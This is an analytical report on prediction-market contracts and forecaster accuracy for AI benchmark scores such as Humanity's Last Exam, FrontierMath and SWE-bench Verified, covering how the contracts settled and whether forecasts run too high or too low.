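No qualifying score reached either contract's threshold, and NO cost 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter on AI leaderboards, reported that Gemini 3 Pro was still at 37.5% when GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it by 6.8 points in March. Gemini 3 Pro's score with tools would have passed both thresholds.

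A price of 12.5% was reasonable for the contract on a 40% score on Humanity's Last Exam. Polymarket's contract on a 40% FrontierMath score was priced at 43% the same day, although Gemini 3 Pro was about 2 points short on both tests. The difference makes sense because Humanity's Last Exam has more questions, so luck affects the score less. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 938 of the 2,500 questions correctly and needed 1,000. The standard deviation due to chance was at most 24 questions per run, so a rerun had less than a 1% chance of gaining the missing 62.

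YES buyers therefore needed a new Gemini 3 model. They were right to expect one, but Google didn't report results for Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro until February, which was too late.

### The ladders for June 2026

Polymarket then offered separate ladders on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, all with a deadline of 30 June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed 45%, and the best GPT model had passed 40%. The table shows prices for the higher thresholds.

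| Contract on Polymarket | Mid-May 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT at 50% | 27% | Between 11% and 30% | Unconfirmed |
| Claude at 45% | 18% | 29% | Unconfirmed |
| Claude at 50% | 9% | 20.5% | Unconfirmed |
| Claude at 55% | 4% | 7.2% | NO under the rules |
| Gemini at 50% | 62% | – | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini at 55% | 27% | 6% | NO under the rules |
| Gemini at 60% | 6% | – | NO under the rules |

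On 24 November 2026, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 54.8%, and no other model had reached 50%. Unless Scale AI had removed a qualifying score listed in June, every contract with a threshold of 55% or 60% settled NO, and at most one of the three 50% contracts paid YES. It is unconfirmed whether the 54.8% score appeared before the deadline.

In mid-May, the three 50% contracts cost 98 cents in total, so traders expected about one to succeed. Those prices were about right if the 54.8% score came before the deadline, and too high otherwise.

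#### GPT

The contract on a GPT model reaching 50% by June 30 cost about 60 cents in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 late that month and reported a score of 41.4%. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* (2026) put GPT-5.4 Pro and the GPT-5.5 models at 43–44.3% in mid-May, when the contract had dropped to 27 cents. The price probably fell because GPT-5.5 disappointed traders, since OpenAI now needed another model within weeks to reach 50%.

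Later price moves contain little information because so little money was traded. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that the price rose to 38 cents by 18 May, with only $94 of trading volume. In mid-June, the price swung between about 11 and 30 cents over two days, and Struct recorded no trade worth more than about $13.

#### Claude

In mid-May, Polymarket's *Claude score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* priced the 45% contract, the lowest still open, at 18 cents, although higher Claude scores had already been reported. Anthropic had reported 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and by May LLM Stats listed Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. Traders evidently understood that these scores wouldn't count and doubted that Scale AI would list a high enough one in time.

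CryptoSlate's *Claude score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* (2026) made the same argument. A YES outcome required Anthropic to have a good enough model, Scale AI to test it, and the score to appear by the deadline. On 16 June, the prices implied that a Claude model that reached 45% had a 71% chance of also reaching 50%, but one that reached 50% had only a 35% chance of reaching 55%. This pattern fits a bet on whether Scale AI would list one much stronger model with a score around 50%.

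The 45% contract cost 23 cents on 8 June, according to Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 45%*. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the obvious candidate to reach that score. But on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, one day after the contract's deadline, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

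This left Scale AI only a few days to test Fable 5, unless the company had special access. In mid-June, Polymarket traders gave a 75% chance that Anthropic would restore the model for American customers by 1 July, according to Struct. Even a return by that date might have been too late for the exam contracts.

#### Gemini and the wrong end date

Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on Humanity's Last Exam by June 30?* (2026) mistakenly displayed end dates of 28 February and 31 March, while its rules gave 30 June. Trackers copied the February date. On 14 June, Orrery's *Expired is not resolved* marked the 55% contract as expired but unresolved, although it had 16 days left and people were still trading it.

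Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 46.4% was enough for the 40% and 45% contracts to settle YES under the June deadline, but both would have settled NO under a 28 February deadline. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February, Gemini 3 Pro still led Scale AI's leaderboard when GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it in March, so no Gemini model can have had a listed score of 40% or more on 28 February.

Judging by the same dates, Scale AI took about two to three weeks to list GPT-5.4 Pro and at least about four weeks to list Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro has a version date of 5 March and, according to The Aggregate Digest, appeared in the week to 25 March. At those speeds, a model released after the middle of June would probably have missed the deadline however well it performed.

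The contract on Gemini reaching 55% on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 28 cents in late May to 6 cents by 12 June. Struct recorded one trader buying about 27 shares at 17 cents and selling them for about 6 cents the same day. The fall made sense, since Google's newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had scored only 40.2%, but a $5 bet could move the price by several cents.

### Model ability or the leaderboard

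The ladder's median in May 2025 was about 53%, 15 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score on Scale AI's leaderboard and 7 points above its score with tools. Counting scores with tools would therefore have removed roughly half of the 2025 error. The rest came from traders expecting models to improve faster than they did.

The leaderboard mattered more in 2026, when both January contracts resolved No on Scale AI's score but would have resolved Yes on Google's score with tools. The low price of the 40% contract suggests that most traders knew Scale AI's score would count, so the market was not far off.

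In the June ladders, the GPT price fell mainly because GPT-5.5 without tools didn't beat its predecessor's listed score. The Gemini contracts also required a better model than Google had. For Claude, the main uncertainty was what Scale AI would list. Anthropic's 46.9% doesn't prove that Scale AI would have measured at least 45%, because the two testers' results could easily differ by 2 points, but that alone doesn't explain a price as low as 18 cents.

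Polymarket later changed the format, and in July 2026 it offered contracts on the score of the next Claude Opus model to appear on the Center for AI Safety's results page. The contracts use the score shown at noon Eastern time on the day after the model first appears, and later revisions don't count. A delay in listing makes a contract fail only if it lasts until the end of the year.

On 27 July, the contract on a 55% score cost 27 cents on Polymarket, according to the tracker Orrery. Its biggest hourly move was a drop of 24.5 points, and the tracker showed no recent trades. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, so these contracts may have settled, but their outcomes are unconfirmed.

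### Contracts that run to the end of 2026

Kalshi also uses the Center for AI Safety's page to settle its contracts on the highest score of 2026, which have a deadline of 31 December. On 21 May, the contract for a score of at least 50% cost 87 cents, the one for 55% cost 63 cents and the one for 60% cost 56 cents, according to Octagon AI. Claude Mythos Preview's reported 64.7% would have met all three thresholds, but the prices were below $1 because that score didn't settle the contracts.

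These prices came from very little trading, with $8.73 traded on the 55% contract and $17.32 on the 60% contract. The contract for a score of 90% even cost a cent more than the one for 85%. By August, Kalshi's prices had risen to 97 cents for 50% and 89 cents for 55%. No Polymarket contract on the highest score of 2026 is known.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI don't always report the same Humanity's Last Exam score for a model. Gemini 3 Pro had 38.3% on the leaderboard quoted by the University of Sydney (2026) in January and 37.5% on Scale AI's. A contract on whether it would reach 38% could have settled yes or no, depending on which leaderboard the contract used. Good Judgment Open (2026), a forecasting site, also used 38.3% as the starting point for its question on the highest score as of 18 December 2026. That question is still open and will settle on a dashboard where the Center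 for AI Safety lists the exam under text capabilities, so the score may leave out the questions with images.

Manifold's contract on a score of 85% before 2027 is also open. It can be settled using research papers or independent tests from reputable institutions, without Scale AI's leaderboard. The highest independent score in autumn 2026 was 61.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. The contract will therefore probably resolve NO unless a developer reports a far higher score with tools and the contract's creator accepts it.

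New versions of the exam make the open contracts harder to settle. On 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released an update of HLE-Rolling, a version that includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Correcting wrong answers should raise scores and adding harder questions should lower them, so the net effect isn't obvious.

Scale AI has a separate leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond), where the top score was 60.6% in October, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. The margins of error suggest that Diamond has about 1,000 questions. If a contract asked whether the top score would reach 60% and named only "Humanity's Last Exam" and Scale AI, it would resolve YES based on Diamond but NO based on the original, where the top score was 54.8% in late November.

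## Whether forecasts of benchmark scores err in one direction

Some people who score AI forecasts conclude that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks. Others argue that forecasters expect too much once a test has become famous, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest's survey of 421 people about 2025 scores suggests instead that forecasts are about right on average. There is evidence for each view, but it comes from different years and different groups of people.

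### Forecasts that were too low

The best evidence of underestimation comes from a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events in general. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI models later achieved, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

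| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of doing at least as well as the models did, unbiased forecasters' answers should average about 50%. Both groups' averages were far below that. But the four results aren't independent, because one surprise about language models could explain every miss. The same people also overestimated climate technology, so they didn't simply underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01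 million.

Forecasts in an earlier contest had erred in the same direction. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four tests as of 30 June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
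| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until June 2025, but models reached 50.3% about three years earlier. Steinhardt also paid a separate team about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of its forecast.

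However, the 50.3% score came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high.

Forecasts made just after that jump were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt personally forecast the June 2023 scores, and the results landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

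#### Underestimates in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored forecasts he made for it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). His forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most other panelists'. The other rows come from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

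| Forecast made | Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| April–May 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

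Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath helps explain the 94% score but not the 40% score, which came on the uncorrected test and beat Todd's forecast a year early. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, is less impressive than it looks because the set had only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct solutions, and the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss, but the question counts the best score by any model, so any of several models could have scored high by luck.

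METR, a research group, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The best model's score was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR published a score for Claude Mythos that was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

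### Tallies of every question

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) tallies the results of a whole set of questions, which is better evidence than a collection of surprises. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy, and 69 had settled unambiguously by June 2023.

Prieto found no overall bias towards forecasting too high or too low across all the questions. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. This supports the view that benchmark forecasts tend to be too low, and the evidence doesn't depend on selecting memorable failures. Its main weakness is its age, since most of the forecasts resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

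Older tallies are less clear about the direction of error. One from July 2021, covering 64 AI questions on Metaculus, found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Another group, made up of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, showed no consistent error in either direction on 34 questions, though these were too few to assess benchmarks separately from other subjects. Metaculus also reviewed 152 of its own AI questions and found that its forecasts beat chance but were worse than its average on other subjects.

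No comparable tally seems to exist for AI contracts on Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of settled forecasts across the whole field of predicting advanced AI.

#### Contracts on other tests

Settled contracts from 2023 and 2024 on MATH, MMLU, GPQA (a science test) and ARC-AGI (an abstract reasoning test) would help show whether forecasts err in one direction, but few prices with recorded dates are available for them. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened four days after the top MATH score jumped to 50.3%. It drew 60 forecasters, and its outcome is unconfirmed.

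The MATH question also raised the problem of whether to count scores achieved with tools. The best score by the end of June 2023 was 69.6%, but in August researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter. One of the test's creators objected that a calculator makes many of the problems far easier. The original contest had ruled calculators out, but the Metaculus question apparently didn't mention them. A forecast of 75% for a date after August could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether scores with tools counted.

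A market on whether an AI would win gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, apparently on Manifold, shows another way a price can be too low. The price fell from about 50% to about 26% in the week before companies announced that their models had reached the gold standard. One trader said people had taken the lack of news as a sign that no company was trying. The price therefore reflected doubts about whether anyone would report a result, as well as doubts about the models.

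Around the same time, another trader bet on rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, believing that people underestimate how fast models improve once they score above 10% on a test. The trader then read the rules and found that the contract counted only entries to a prize competition, which allowed about $50 of computing per entry and no access to models over the internet. Grok 4, the new model whose result had seemed to favor the bet, didn't qualify.

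### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey is the best evidence that forecasts are about right. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents could skip any question and could give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the five benchmarks.

| Test | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
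|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

Where the table gives two starting scores, AI Digest updated the figure after OpenAI announced o3. RE-Bench uses a scale on which 0 matches the code that the model starts with and 1 matches a solution by human experts, rather than a percentage.

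Across all five tests, about 81% of respondents' intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% they were aiming for. But only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and those people may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also seems to have calculated the share for OSWorld before it revised that test's result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

That revision doubled the median forecast's error on OSWorld, from 6.3 points to 12.6. Across the four tests scored in percent, results averaged about 6.5 points above the median forecasts. The average error, regardless of direction, was about 10 points. "About right" therefore describes the forecasts well for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and loosely for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, but it doesn't describe the Cybench forecast.

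Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and the stronger models of late 2025 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers change the test continuously and altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so the end-of-year score came from a somewhat different test than the one respondents had in mind.

Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Anthropic nevertheless published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had managed to set up.

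Respondents also erred in both directions on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

#### Who answered

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 421 respondents, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from these machines, such as human extinction, above 10%.

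These people expected much faster progress than the public does, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a typical person would have done. Even with those expectations, their median forecasts of Cybench and OSWorld scores were too low.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The first group's forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

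### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

The survey's FrontierMath median of 40%, apparently its most successful forecast, combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median was around 30 points too low before o3 was announced and around 10 points too high afterward, which implies medians of roughly 10% and 50%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's announced score had already passed the earlier group's median for the end of 2025.

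The leaderboard in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes 138 people who answered before o3 was announced and 275 who answered after, and their combined median happened to be close to the result. FrontierMath would now be a standard example of underestimation if AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December 2024, and of overestimation if it had opened the survey on 21 December.

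One respondent's forecasts show the same effect. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third, registered predictions on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced. Cotra later reported in the blog Planned Obsolescence that these predictions had been too high for nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath.

Forecasters overreacted to o3, but by much less than they had underestimated progress beforehand. The typical FrontierMath forecast rose about 40 points when it should have risen about 30, so its error still fell by two-thirds.

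### Tests that had become famous

The clearest overestimates are on SWE-bench Verified. One is the survey's forecast of 88%. Another is from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, which predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best score by then was 74.5%, so models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, called this progress surprisingly slow. It estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its measures, though Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

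Metaculus forecasters also overestimated scores on Humanity's Last Exam. At some point in 2025 or later, their median forecast for the best score before 2026 was 51.9%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 40.1% to 62.5%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Scale AI's leaderboard, which was below that range, but its score with tools was inside it.

These errors in early 2025 followed jumps to record scores on all three tests. Several of those records came from an unusually expensive setup or one with extra tools. The tests' fame doesn't explain the errors well, because FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were at least as famous at the end of 2025, when traders began to underestimate how soon models would reach the highest thresholds.

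### Why the direction changes

#### The starting score

Many forecasters take the latest score and add a year's progress, so an error in the starting score shifts the forecast by the same amount. AI Digest told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to 45% would have given 72% and halved their error.

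Even the 45% figure was out of date, because nobody had published a Cybench score for o3. On OpenAI's set of professional hacking problems, o3 scored 58% and o1 scored 23%. Much of the progress that respondents failed to predict had therefore happened before the year began.

FrontierMath had the opposite problem, because the starting score came from OpenAI's more generous test. People who answered after o3 expected a gain of about 26 points. If they had added that gain to Epoch AI's 18.7%, they would have forecast about 45% and cut their error by more than half.

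#### The shape of the curve

Todd gives another reason for low forecasts. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the score rise two points and expects two more will guess far too low.

The odds of solving a problem are the number solved for each one failed. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so does going from 80% to 90%. If the odds grow at a constant percentage rate, scores rise slowly at the bottom of the scale, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Forecasters who extend past scores in a straight line should therefore guess too low on hard tests and too high on ones that models have nearly solved.

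| Test | Starting score | Growth in odds implied by the median forecast | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 6.0 times | 3.5 times |

The errors are in the direction this explanation predicts, but the curve can't fully explain them. If it did, the odds would have grown at similar rates on all three tests. On SWE-bench Verified they grew less than half as fast as on the other two, and from o3's 71.7% they grew by a factor of only 1.7. The remaining tasks there really were harder for models to solve.

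#### Jumps

A record score can jump suddenly but falls only if someone withdraws or corrects it, so large forecasting errors are mostly underestimates. On MATH in 2022, forecasts were 38 points too low because the record jumped. Without that jump, they would have been 6 points too high.

Counting how often forecasts are too high or too low can give a different answer about bias than averaging their errors. Suppose a benchmark score has a 30% chance of rising 40 points in the next year and a 70% chance of rising 5. The average gain is 15.5 points. A forecaster who predicts that average will be too high 70% of the time, but over many such forecasts the errors will average out to zero. Predicting the median gain of 5 points will be exactly right 70% of the time and 35 points too low the rest of the time.

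A threshold contract avoids this problem, because its price can reflect the 30% chance of a jump directly.

#### How far ahead people forecast

How far ahead a forecast is made probably matters less than whether scores jump before the outcome. A longer wait leaves more time for a jump, which may be why the 2022 tournament's forecasts, made up to three years ahead, were so far off. But Prieto found that accuracy didn't depend on the time between a question's closing and its outcome, and the experts' forecast of METR's time horizon for December 2026 was nearly out of date before their survey closed.

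#### Traders and survey respondents

Traders and survey respondents gave similar forecasts when they answered similar questions at similar times. In February 2025, the implied medians of Manifold's cash-prize markets were about 56% for FrontierMath and 86% for SWE-bench Verified. Survey respondents who answered after o3 was announced forecast about 50% on FrontierMath, and the forecast from the full survey was 88% on SWE-bench Verified. The traders had also seen o3-mini's 32% on FrontierMath, which could explain much of the gap on that test.

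The difference between Manifold's traders and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much larger. In July 2025, Manifold's expected top FrontierMath score for the end of that year was 55%. A month later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The traders overestimated the score and the panel underestimated it. Since traders and AI Digest's respondents agreed so closely, the difference probably came from who took part rather than whether they were trading. Manifold and AI Digest both attract people who follow AI news closely, while the panel includes superforecasters and academics from many fields.

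### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions run until 31 December, so there are no final results yet. Early in the year, the 24 traders on Manifold's copy of the FrontierMath Tier 4 question gave a 13% chance to a score of 80% or more, and the prices implied a median of about 64%. By 9 May, with 33 traders, the chance had risen to 16% and the median to about 68%.

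Those forecasts were far below GPT-6 Astra's 98%, though the correction of the test explains much of the gap. On an unrecorded date, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* put the probability of a score of at least 80% at 98.9% for Tier 4 and 99% for Tiers 1–3. They evidently expected scores on the corrected test to count.

Cotra's errors also changed direction. After overestimating scores on most benchmarks in 2025, Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 would be about 80% at the end of the year. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 80% in June, again partly because of the correction.

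Cotra also listed ten practical tasks, from planning a child's birthday party to publishing a mathematics paper, and gave AI either about an 80% or about a 20% chance of managing each one during 2026. In January, several people whose views Cotra respected said the forecasts were probably too optimistic. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than forecast. Mathematics was furthest ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad, while planning events and making videos were roughly on schedule. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favor AI.
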